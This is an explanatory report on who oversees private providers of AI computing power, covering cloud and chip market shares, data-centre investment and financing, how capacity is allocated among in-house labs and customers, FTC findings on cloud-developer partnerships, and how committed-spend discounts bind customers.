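# Who oversees private providers of AI computing power: investment, access and the case for public-interest duties

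## What are compute providers, and which of their decisions affect the public?

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and inference is the calculation a finished model performs each time somebody puts a question to it. A compute provider is a firm that owns or operates this capacity and rents it to others. A small number of private companies build most of the world's supply, set its price and choose who may use it. Their choices also affect people who have no contract with them, such as households that share a power grid with a data centre. Public bodies oversee parts of this business, but scholars were rather late to ask whether they oversee the parts that matter and whether the law should give providers duties to the public.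 Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) still complained in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that the debate about regulating AI had included little discussion of the industry's market structure.

AI companies' use of compute has grown very fast. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough electricity for roughly 1.5 million average American homes, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training and about half to serving users. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10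 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Both companies own at most a small part of the hardware they use and rent the rest.

### The four layers of AI supply

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers, each of which depends on those beneath it.

The bottom layer is chips, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs were designed to draw images, but they turned out to suit AI because they carry out many small calculations at the same time. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them with machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, can supply. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, called TPU and Trainium respectively.

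The cloud is the layer above the chips, made up of the data centres, servers, storage and network links that customers reach over the internet. Its most basic form is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which providers rent out raw computing, storage and networking without finished software. Providers also sell "platform" services, which add tools for building programs. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) notes that the line between the two has long been blurry and that market analysts often count them together. A legislator who wanted to impose duties on only one of them would have to define that line.

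The model layer includes the data, the trained models and the means of accessing them, such as an interface that lets another company's software send questions to a model. The top layer is applications, the products people use. Narechania and Sitaraman illustrate the chain with a request to ChatGPT. When they wrote, the application used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, which used chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

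Compute providers occupy the second layer. Ramzanali observes that legislators have paid less attention to this layer than to those on either side of it. The US Congress has spent heavily on domestic chip manufacturing, and American states have passed laws on particular applications such as election deepfakes, but the cloud layer between them has drawn much less spending and legislation.

### Who the providers are

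Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud lead the cloud layer. They are usually called hyperscalers, though some analysts, including Epoch AI, also use the word for Oracle and Meta. Each of the three sells hundreds of products, from databases to cybersecurity, and AI chips are just one product line.

Specialised AI clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which the trade press calls neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips. Nine of them ranked among the forty largest cloud providers by revenue in mid-2026, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). They compete with the hyperscalers but also supply them. Microsoft rents capacity from specialised clouds and resells it to its own customers, so a customer may have a contract with one firm while its work runs on another firm's machines.

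Other companies build computing capacity mainly for their own use. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has one of the largest stocks of AI chips in the world but no cloud division. It uses the chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and to train its own models. It also has contracts to rent capacity from Google and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Firms move between these groups. The developer xAI used to own most of the compute it ran on. SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026 and then began to rent some of that capacity to outsiders, including Anthropic and Google. By the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX was the sixth-largest cloud infrastructure company in the world. A statute that listed the cloud providers of 2025 by name would have missed SpaceX. This is a reason to base any duty on what a firm does with its capacity rather than on the group it started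 in.

### Market shares, and what they measure

Commentators most often quote figures from Synergy Research Group, which estimates each company's revenue from IaaS, platform services and "hosted private cloud" (capacity that a provider runs for a single customer). Haranas (2026) reports the latest figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Worldwide spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $168 billion, 55 percent more than a year earlier. AWS took 26 percent, Microsoft 19 percent and Google Cloud 16 percent. A year earlier, they had held 29, 20 and 13 percent. Google's gain offset most of the other two companies' losses, so the combined share fell only from 62 to 61 percent.

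Those are shares of all cloud services, so they include a bank storing its records with AWS as well as a laboratory training a language model there. Finding out who controls the capacity for AI requires a count of AI chips instead, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attempts. It converts every type of chip into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, and uses company accounts, analysts' reports and news of large purchases to assign the chips to owners. The results are rather different from the cloud shares.

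| Firm | Share of cloud infrastructure revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Place among owners of AI chips, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | 26% | One of the four largest |
| Microsoft (Azure) | 19% | One of the four largest |
| Google (Google Cloud) | 16% | The largest, with about 25% of the world total |
| Oracle | 4% | One of five US firms that together own 71% |
| Alibaba | 4% | Part of a Chinese total of just over 5% |
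| Meta | No cloud division | One of the four largest |

Google ranks third by cloud revenue but first by chips. Most of its lead in chips comes from its own TPUs, which Epoch AI counts alongside the chips Google buys from others. Much of this hardware earns no cloud revenue because Google keeps it for search, advertising and its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Meta does not appear in the cloud revenue column but has a very large share of the chips. By contrast, Synergy gives Anthropic 2 percent of the cloud market, evidently for the services it sells, since it owns very little hardware.

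Ownership is also becoming more concentrated on this measure. Epoch AI estimates that the five American firms at the top (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent by the end of 2025. These numbers are uncertain because they rest on public disclosures and informed guesswork, leave out chips smuggled into China, and rate each chip by its peak speed, which is only a rough guide to its usefulness. They also go out of date quickly. The world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, as Emberson shows in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so if that pace held, most of the chips in use in December 2026 arrived after the count. Still, the gap between Meta's two entries is too wide for such errors to explain.

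### One company in several roles

Vertical integration means that one company operates at several layers of the supply chain. In AI it often involves more, because a cloud company may supply a developer, own part of it, sell its products and compete with it at the same time.

Anthropic's ties to Amazon and Google are the largest current example. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, drew the details from the final prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic told investors that its partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". When its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent. Both also supply Anthropic with computing capacity. It had promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at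 least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it used the capacity. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces, including Microsoft's, brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, and the cloud companies keep a fee on each sale. Google and Amazon also compete with Anthropic through their own models, Gemini and Nova.

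Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a cloud company short of chips might serve its own needs first, or those of another developer in which it has invested, and might learn things about Anthropic's business that help it compete. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is evidence that the conflict exists, not that Amazon or Google has ever acted on it. Their Anthropic shares were worth about $308 billion at the offer price, and a cloud company that denied Anthropic chips would damage its own investment and lose marketplace fees. The shares also carry no votes, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control. Anthropic does not depend on a single supplier either. It trains and runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, although Amazon remains its main cloud provider.

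None of that protects a developer that Amazon and Google hold no stake in. If chips run short, that developer competes for them with the providers' own laboratories and with companies whose success earns the providers money. The conflict of interest may therefore harm Anthropic least, although it has disclosed the conflict at length, and harm smaller firms with no such ties to disclose most.

### Investment decisions and access decisions

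Providers make two kinds of decision that matter to outsiders. Investment decisions, such as choosing a site for a data centre, cover how much capacity to build, where, when and for whom. Access decisions, such as SpaceX's decision to open its existing machines to Anthropic, cover who may use the capacity, at what price and with what priority, and when the provider may refuse or end service.

The distinction is useful because the two kinds of decision affect different people and differ in how easily they can be reversed. A data centre stays where the company put it, and its neighbours live with the power lines and water use for as long as it runs. A provider can change its prices or its queue much faster, unless a contract prevents it. But the first kind of decision constrains the second. Anthropic's promises to Google and Amazon are an example of committed capacity, which a customer reserves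 and agrees to pay for over months or years. Commitments on that scale give a provider the confidence to build, but they also give one customer a claim on much of the new capacity before anyone else can ask for it.

Compute providers make some access decisions internally, outside any market. Google, for example, divides its chips among cloud customers, its own products and Google DeepMind without a published price list. The split affects every outside customer, because Google cannot rent out a chip that it has assigned to Gemini.

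### The public interests at stake

Five interests recur in arguments about these decisions. Fair access means that a start-up, a university or a provider's own competitor can obtain capacity on terms that do not depend on whom the provider favours. Reliability means that services people depend on keep running; cloud outages have already grounded flights and halted government services, as Ramzanali notes. Safety concerns what customers do with powerful computing and how well providers protect it from theft and sabotage. Burdens on people who are not customers include higher electricity bills, strained water supplies and pollution. The fifth interest is influence over the direction of AI, because whoever allocates compute helps to decide which models exist and whose purposes they serve. Narechania and Sitaraman fear that this could give a few companies outsized power over public information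 and politics.

These interests conflict. A provider that investigates its customers thoroughly to improve safety will turn away some honest ones, and one that keeps spare machines to improve reliability will draw more power from the grid.

### Three tests for an oversight gap

Ramzanali calls the cloud market "unregulated". That is fair in the sense that the United States has no dedicated cloud regulator, but general competition, securities and electricity laws apply to parts of the business, and the term doesn't show what they miss. It is more useful to ask, for each decision, whether a public body has the duty to examine it, the information to judge it and the power to change the outcome. If a decision has public consequences and any of these is missing, there is an oversight gap.

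Effective oversight requires power, a duty and information. An agency with power but no duty may never examine a case. An agency with a duty but no information has to rely on what the company tells it, and one that has both but lacks power can do little more than publish a report. A gap in oversight shows where nobody outside the company is in a position to object. It doesn't by itself justify a new law, since review takes time and money and a regulator can make worse decisions than the firm it supervises.

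The public knows about the $121.3 billion that Anthropic promised to Google because American law requires a company that offers shares to the public to describe its important commitments. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces that law, therefore had a good deal of information and could hold up Anthropic's share sale until the paperwork satisfied it. But its duty is to see that investors learn what they need to know. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares. The SEC has no duty to consider, and no power to decide, whether Google should promise so much capacity to one developer and what that leaves for others.

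Outsiders can only estimate how much of its computing power Google allocates to its own AI laboratory. Epoch AI's best estimate is that Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100 chips in December 2025, out of roughly 5 million that Google owned, with a plausible range of 1 million to 2.5 million. An official who wanted to know whether Google favors its own laboratory over paying customers would have to start from that range or find a legal power to make Google disclose the actual figure.

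## How do firms decide how much computing capacity to build?

A provider has to decide how many chips to buy before it can divide them between its own laboratory and its customers. Amazon's capital spending, the money it puts into long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, was $128 billion in 2025. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that it plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, though that includes robots and satellites as well as data centres. *“恭喜你把现金流搞成负的！”亚马逊AI基建烧钱内幕曝光* (黄, 2026), summarising a Business Insider report, gives plans of $195 billion to $205 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, $175 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. (Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, from the same month, has about $170 billion for Microsoft.) The four plans add up to as much as $745 billion.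 Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) puts the same companies' 2025 spending at about $410 billion.

Their commitments for later years are even larger. By late October 2026, these four firms and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Future leases account for $1.3 trillion, and other orders, such as equipment and energy, for $1.9 trillion. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Adding these commitments to the annual figures would count some money twice, since an order for servers becomes capital spending when the servers arrive.

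### From forecast to contract

If Amazon were considering a new block of 100,000 accelerators, or AI chips, it would start with a forecast of demand, which only its own managers could overrule. They can learn a good deal about demand from existing orders. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that customers have ordered $578 billion in services that AWS has yet to deliver. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in an October interview that AWS had sold its capacity for 2026, nearly all of 2027's and a large part of 2028's, apart from a portion it always keeps for pay-as-you-go customers (华尔街见闻, *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求*, 2026).

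Forecasts still go wrong. In 2023 Amazon's infrastructure managers promised Jassy that AWS's shortage would end by 2027, but the company now expects demand to exceed supply that year too. This comes from a recording of a staff meeting, which Business Insider obtained and 龙 describes in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*.

Amazon's board then has to approve the spending, usually as part of a budget that covers many sites. Shareholders don't vote on individual data centres, but they can sell their shares. Amazon's share price fell 7 percent in after-hours trading when it published its October results, partly because investors worried about how much cash it was using, but Jassy kept to the planned $220 billion.

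The chip order is the first stage at which an outside company can turn a firm down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, closely monitors how the company divides its chips among cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. If Nvidia gives a buyer low priority, the buyer has to wait or use other chips. Amazon can use its own Trainium chips for some work, but specialised AI cloud companies usually don't design their own.

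The site needs permission from local government and a utility with spare power and the lines to carry it, on terms that electricity regulators help to set. This is now the slowest part. Cleanview Research estimates that Amazon operates 13.9 gigawatts of data centres in the United States, with another 44 gigawatts in development across 16 states. In West Texas, plumbers and electricians are so scarce that Amazon is paying to house them near the site. The company also keeps an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk", which tracks, among other things, agreements under which it may lose grid capacity if a project misses a deadline. Such agreements discourage the company from pausing a project, even if the demand forecast has changed.

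Lenders and landlords can refuse to finance the block of computing capacity, or ask for more interest or rent. A large customer can refuse to sign a contract for it, which may well end the project if the builder lacks Amazon's wealth.

Many people can stop an investment for their own reasons. A council may object to the noise, and a bank may doubt that the borrower will repay. But none of them is responsible for assessing whether the country needs another 100,000 accelerators, or whether five companies, each planning for the same customers, will build too many.

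### Leases, debt and suppliers that finance their customers

Until recently the largest companies could pay for data centres out of their profits. In the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion in cash, 29 percent more than a year earlier, but its free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) was minus $42.4 billion. Free cash flow has also turned negative at Alphabet and Meta. Companies in this position need outside funding, which they can raise in several ways.

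A technology company can lease a data centre instead of building its own. A property developer borrows to build it, and the company rents it for as long as 30 years. A little under half of Meta's $800 billion in commitments is for leases that have not started. Under American accounting rules, a lease goes on the balance sheet only when it begins, so a company can owe decades of rent that its reported debts don't yet include.

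A company can also sell chips and rent them back. According to 龙, the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Amazon was seeking to sell about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to a company set up for the purpose, which would borrow most of the price. Amazon would own no part of that company and would pay it rent. Amazon would get its cash back early, and outside investors would take on some of the risk that the chips lose value faster than expected.

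Some of the finance comes from inside the industry. Oracle plans to use supplier financing and customer prepayments to reduce the upfront costs of its projects, as IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) reports. Nvidia helps some of its customers grow because the largest cloud companies are making their own chips to reduce their reliance on Nvidia, and it wants other buyers, according to Gardizy's *Why Nvidia Aids Cloud Rivals of AWS, Google and Microsoft*. It also plans to invest up to $3 billion in a power company behind Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, The Information's *Nvidia to Invest Up to $3 Billion in Blackstone-Backed Power Firm* reports. Similarly, Amazon and Google are both investors in Anthropic and suppliers to it.

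There are good reasons for such deals. A chip maker understands the equipment better than a bank does, and a young provider that can't borrow cheaply may add to competition. But the deals make demand harder to judge, because the supplier's own money funds some of its sales. They also concentrate losses, because if AI services earn less than hoped, the supplier loses both future orders and the value of its investment.

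### What an idle hour costs

If each accelerator in the new block costs $40,000, including its share of the building, cooling and network, the block costs $4 billion, about a week's spending under Amazon's plan for 2026. Over an assumed useful life of five years, the firm can sell up to 43,800 hours on each accelerator, and the capital cost per hour sold depends on how many it sells. The last column is for equipment that has no power for its first six months but still goes out of date at the same time.

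| Share of available hours sold | Capital cost per hour sold, power ready at once | Capital cost per hour sold, power six months late |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.91 | $1.01 |
| 80% | $1.14 | $1.27 |
| 50% | $1.83 | $2.03 |
| 30% | $3.04 | $3.38 |

Interest, power and staff are additional costs. If the builder borrowed the whole $4 billion at 8 percent, the first year's interest would add about 46 cents to the cost of each hour at 80 percent use and 73 cents at 50 percent. Builders also want their money back well before the chips wear out. Jassy says that most server agreements run for five years and usually break even after three. On the figures here, to break even in three years, the builder would need to earn about $1.90 an hour after running costs at 80 percent use, or $3.04 at 50 percent.

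This is why builders want to sign large customers in advance. If one AI laboratory reserves 80,000 of the 100,000 accelerators for five years and pays whether or not it uses them, the builder has sold 80 percent of its computing hours before construction starts and can show the contract to a bank. Signing a thousand small customers to bring in the same income would take longer, and many would leave within the year.

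The arrangement also shapes what gets built. A laboratory that trains large models wants tens of thousands of chips in one place on one fast network, so it needs a remote site with well over 100 megawatts of power. A hospital research group that needs fifty chips for a month might prefer something smaller and nearer, but it can't promise five years of payments, so nobody designs a data centre around it. Jassy describes AI demand as a barbell, with laboratories at one end, companies automating customer service and similar work at the other, and ordinary business software in the middle. He expects almost all of that software to use AI within five to seven years, but thinks inference still costs about ten times too much. The capacity being built now is therefore mostly for demand at the two ends.

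A signed contract is also only as reliable as the customer's ability to pay. Anthropic can meet its commitments to Google and Amazon only if it earns enough. Some commitments are much shorter than the useful life of the assets behind them. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026).

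### What the builder's calculation leaves out

The sums above leave out several effects on people other than the builder. A university team that publishes a better way to detect tumours helps thousands of people who pay the cloud provider nothing. The provider counts only what the team can pay, so it will tend to build too little for this kind of customer. A data centre can also raise other users' electricity bills, which gives the provider an incentive to build too much unless regulators make it cover the increase.

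Losses that spread through lenders are harder to see in advance. Specialised AI clouds have taken on heavy debts, and The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors' worry about them. If one of these firms fails and its lender seizes the chips, the lender will want to sell them quickly. That lowers the price of the chips that secure other firms' loans, and those lenders may then refuse to renew. The first borrower and its lender have no reason to account for that damage when they agree on a loan. Rich Privorotsky, a trader at Goldman Sachs, warned clients in October that investors' reassessment of the sector might become a systemic risk, though he also thought that computing capacity with a power supply was undeniably scarce.

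These effects don't cancel out neatly, and nobody has good figures for all of them. They could leave a country with both too many giant training sites and too few machines for its universities.

The case for leaving the decision to firms is that they bear most of the consequences. If Amazon builds too much, its shareholders lose money, and they accepted that risk when they bought the shares. A regulator that guaranteed a return on approved projects would move some of that risk to customers. Private builders have also been quick, perhaps quicker than any public works programme. Amazon (2026) announced that AWS's sales grew 39.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest rate in nearly five years. Jassy told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, a pace that would fill the imaginary block of 100,000 in a little over two weeks.

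Jassy adds that a building needs two years' notice and lasts for thirty years, while servers need only a few months' notice. A company that finds it has overestimated demand can therefore limit its losses by leaving the building empty and not buying the servers, since an empty building loses much less money than one full of unused chips.

### Shortage and surplus in the same autumn

In 2026 Amazon acquired servers for some data centres that didn't have the electricity to run them. Amazon used to take ownership of server racks when they reached a data centre. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt it takes ownership sooner, and it expected about $5 billion of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion every month after that, according to internal emails described in TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout*. The racks for those sites went into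 warehouses, and one Amazon team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing them.

Amazon calls this "best business practice", and it may be right. If chips are harder to get than warehouse space, a company that waits until the power is on could find that its rivals have bought them all. A six-month delay adds only 13 cents an hour to the capital cost at 80 percent use, which is little for a company with a $578 billion backlog to pay to secure its chips. But while a rack waits in Amazon's warehouse, a smaller provider that has power but no chips can't use it. The price of the rack doesn't include that loss, and if every large buyer reasons the same way, they make the shortage worse.

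The market for AI chips appeared to swing from shortage to glut within six weeks in late 2026. In mid-October, an index of hourly rents for Nvidia's B200 chip outside the largest clouds stood at $6.01, up about 40 percent from January and close to its March record. In November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which relays the same reporting.

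Parekh reports that SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from as much as $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid. Parekh also reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX offered to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate. Brokers said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had reserved and didn't need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

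Both sets of facts can be true because the word "chip" covers several different goods. A rack in a warehouse adds no capacity until somebody connects it. A small cluster cannot replace a large one for training a large model. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed the price cut for small clusters but said that prices for large ones were still rising. His claim warrants some caution because he is selling both. Prices also depend on when renters need the chips. Hourly B200 rents fell by only about 9 percent in November, much less than multi-year rents, as one would expect if renters thought chips would be plentiful later. JPMorgan estimated in June that chip makers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026.

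A few weeks of falling rents don't prove that the industry has overbuilt. B200 rents were still 48 percent higher than in late August, on Parekh's figures. Part of the fall came from new American rules that stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, which left more of those chips for customers in the United States. 财联社 also says that higher borrowing costs and construction delays cooled demand for Nvidia's chips.

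The change in rents in autumn 2026 is stronger evidence against the claim that investors alone carry the risk. Amazon can afford to keep a warehouse full of unused racks. A specialised cloud company that borrowed on the basis of October's rents may be unable to repay its loans at December's lower rents, and its lenders and customers would then share the loss. The claim about speed holds up better, although companies can buy chips much faster than they can connect them to power. None of this suggests that a public planner would have forecast the rents of late 2026 more accurately, since the government's own rule changed them.

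### What securities disclosure reveals and omits

Listed companies' accounts supply most of the totals above. They show capital spending, free cash flow, future leases and purchase commitments, so investors can judge roughly how much a company is risking. Comparing companies is harder because Meta's commitments include consumer hardware, Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences, and, when Bloomberg made its count, Microsoft had not updated its purchase and construction figures since June, as IT之家 notes. The $3 trillion total also excludes existing leases and debts.

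The omissions matter more to anyone interested in the public consequences. A $4 billion block is less than 2 percent of Amazon's annual spending, too little to matter much to an investor. Amazon therefore needn't disclose in its accounts where the block is, whether it has power, what share of its hours it sells or how much of it one customer has reserved. The public learned about the racks in the warehouses because somebody gave Business Insider the emails. A specialised cloud company that has never sold shares or bonds to the public may publish no such accounts, though its debts could harm its lenders more than Amazon's idle racks will harm Amazon.

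## How do providers decide who gets capacity, and on what terms?

A customer that rents an Nvidia chip from a cloud company depends on decisions by both companies. Nvidia decides how many chips the cloud company may buy. The cloud company decides how many to keep for its own teams and rents out the rest on terms that put some customers ahead of others. Outsiders see little of this beyond the list prices.

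### From Nvidia to the clouds

The Information expects Jensen Huang's oversight of how Nvidia allocates its chips to become more important as worries about a glut grow. Ramzanali points out that Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and Nebius, which compete for its chips with companies in which it has no stake. Nvidia has also rented out computing power in competition with its own customers, though The Information reported in December 2025 that it was retreating from that business. A stake gives Nvidia a reason to favour a company, but that isn't evidence that it does. It also has a reason not to, since a hyperscaler that felt cheated could invest more in its own chips.

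The chain can be longer than this. In 2025, Google agreed to supply OpenAI with computing capacity, some of which CoreWeave was to provide, so OpenAI's supply also depended on how many chips Nvidia sold to CoreWeave.

### Dividing capacity inside a cloud company

In 2025 Google set up a committee of senior executives to divide computing capacity among Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and its consumer products, according to 董's *Agentic AI新趋势*, which summarises American press reports. The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) reports that Google describes its method as a "rigorous, ongoing process" that balances current customers' needs against long-term research. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that its leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models.

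Some of Google's researchers apparently object to how the company allocates its computing power. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* reported that by spring 2026 Google Cloud had more than $460 billion in signed contracts still to fulfil, and Google's own scientists were queueing for the remaining capacity. Noam Shazeer, one of its best-known AI researchers, left that summer, reportedly because he was unhappy with his access to computing power. By August, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* had concluded that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had won the internal contest over capacity.

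In May 2026, 董 writes, managers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also told engineers to save computing capacity wherever they could so that outside customers would have enough. Teams received deadlines for cutting their use. The shortage had spread from AI chips to ordinary processors, which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) use heavily. One engineer said requests for these processors used to take hours and now took days. AWS replied that it could still meet the vast majority of demand from both staff and customers.

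Critics of vertical integration usually fear that a cloud company will serve its own laboratory first. These accounts, which come partly from disappointed researchers, suggest that a customer with a large signed contract can get capacity ahead of the laboratory. That is somewhat reassuring for Anthropic, but less so for a small company, which has neither an executive on the committee nor a contract big enough to influence its decisions.

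### Committed, on-demand and interruptible service

Cloud companies sell the capacity that is left in three main ways.

| Type of service | What the customer promises | What the provider promises | What happens in a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed capacity | To pay for months or years, whether or not it uses the machines | The reserved machines for the whole term | The customer keeps its machines |
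| On-demand | To pay for the time it uses | Nothing until it assigns a machine | The customer may find none free |
| Interruptible, or "spot" | To pay a much lower price for the time it uses | The machine until the provider wants it back, with two minutes' notice at AWS | The customer loses its machines first |

Interruptible service suits jobs that can save their progress and resume later, such as some kinds of model training, but not a hospital that needs an answer while the patient is in the room. Large customers may also promise to spend a set amount with one provider in return for a discount, but that promise doesn't by itself reserve any machines.

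When Jassy said AWS had sold nearly all its capacity for 2027, he meant "all the big chunks", as quoted in The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. Amazon holds back some capacity for on-demand customers and for Bedrock, its service for running ready-made AI models. But engineers discussing his remarks reported trouble getting even ordinary servers on demand, from AWS and other providers, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026).

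People who can't get a server are more likely to join such a discussion than people who can, so their reports are weak evidence of how common the problem is. They do fit the other evidence. A consultant who helps companies use AWS told reporters that summer that he had seen no shortage of ordinary processors for customers with commitments, but that interruptible servers had become hard to get in large numbers. The shortage mainly affected customers who hadn't committed in advance to pay. How badly it hurts them depends on how much capacity Amazon holds back, which Jassy didn't disclose.

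### What the FTC found in three partnerships

The best official evidence about private terms comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over their partnership agreements and internal documents about strategy, exclusivity and competition. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information without suspecting anyone of an offence. The FTC published the resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), in January 2025, using material the companies had supplied up to September 2024. The report omits trade secrets, often including which company wrote a document, and does not assess whether anyone broke the law.

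The partnerships tied investment to cloud spending. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google had invested $2.55 billion. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. One cloud company had said publicly that it negotiated investments and spending commitments separately, but internal documents suggest that several companies saw the two as linked. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the deal. Another noted that it risked little by building capacity for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money.

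Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and by 2020 it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. At least one agreement also required parity between the developer's own service and its partner's cloud, so the developer couldn't release a new model to its own customers before the cloud company could offer it, or keep a much better version for itself.

The FTC found that some partners received significantly larger discounts than certain discounts the cloud companies advertised. Ramzanali cites this as evidence that hyperscalers give better prices to companies they invest in. That may be true, but the FTC did not collect the prices other large customers had negotiated privately, and its staff said they couldn't tell how the partners' discounts compared with those.

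Ramzanali also cites the report for the claim that one hyperscaler gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner, but the published text supports only a weaker claim. A cloud company wrote internally in 2023 that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of GPU time and couldn't sign long contracts. The FTC's staff saw indications that the partners' needs had at times left too little for other developers. They didn't describe any particular start-up losing its place to a partner, and they didn't know whether the shortage had continued. Another internal document comes closer to a general explanation. Its author complained that "a few large customers" with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, and that this was "driving hoarding behavior".

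Both documents appear in the part of the report that the commissioners disagreed about. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but called that part speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". This is a fair criticism of the staff's forecasts, which a study of three deals can't support. It applies less to the quotations, which record what cloud companies said internally about their own shortages.

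Several of the terms have changed since the report. Within days, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI but kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, which it gave up in October 2025. By then, Reuters had reported Google's deal to supply OpenAI, calling it a surprising collaboration between competitors. Google now sells some of its TPUs, whereas in 2025 customers could only rent them through its cloud. Anthropic now sells Claude through Microsoft as well as through its two original partners.

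Anthropic now depends less on any one cloud company, but its spending commitments to Amazon and Google have grown from at least $7 billion to at least $231 billion. Outsiders can't tell whether the parity requirement is still in force, because the FTC never revealed whose agreement contained it.

### Discounts that bind

A discount for committed spending can keep a customer from using a rival even when the contract allows it. Suppose a customer needs computing power that would cost $10 million a year at list prices. If the customer commits to buying all of it from one provider, it gets 25 percent off and pays $7.5 million. If it moves $3 million of that use to a rival, its discount on the remaining $7 million falls to 10 percent, and it pays the first provider $6.3 million. The customer then saves money only if the rival charges less than $1.2 million for work with a list price of $3 million,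 a discount of more than 60 percent.

The rival could match the first provider's 25 percent discount by charging $2.25 million. But it would have to cut its price by another $1.05 million to offset the discount the customer would lose on the use that stays with the first provider. The rival's disadvantage grows when the customer can move less of its use.

| List price of the use moved | Bill from the first provider for the rest | Most the rival can charge | Cut below list price |
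|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Nothing | $7.5 million | 25% |
| $5 million | $4.5 million | $3 million | 40% |
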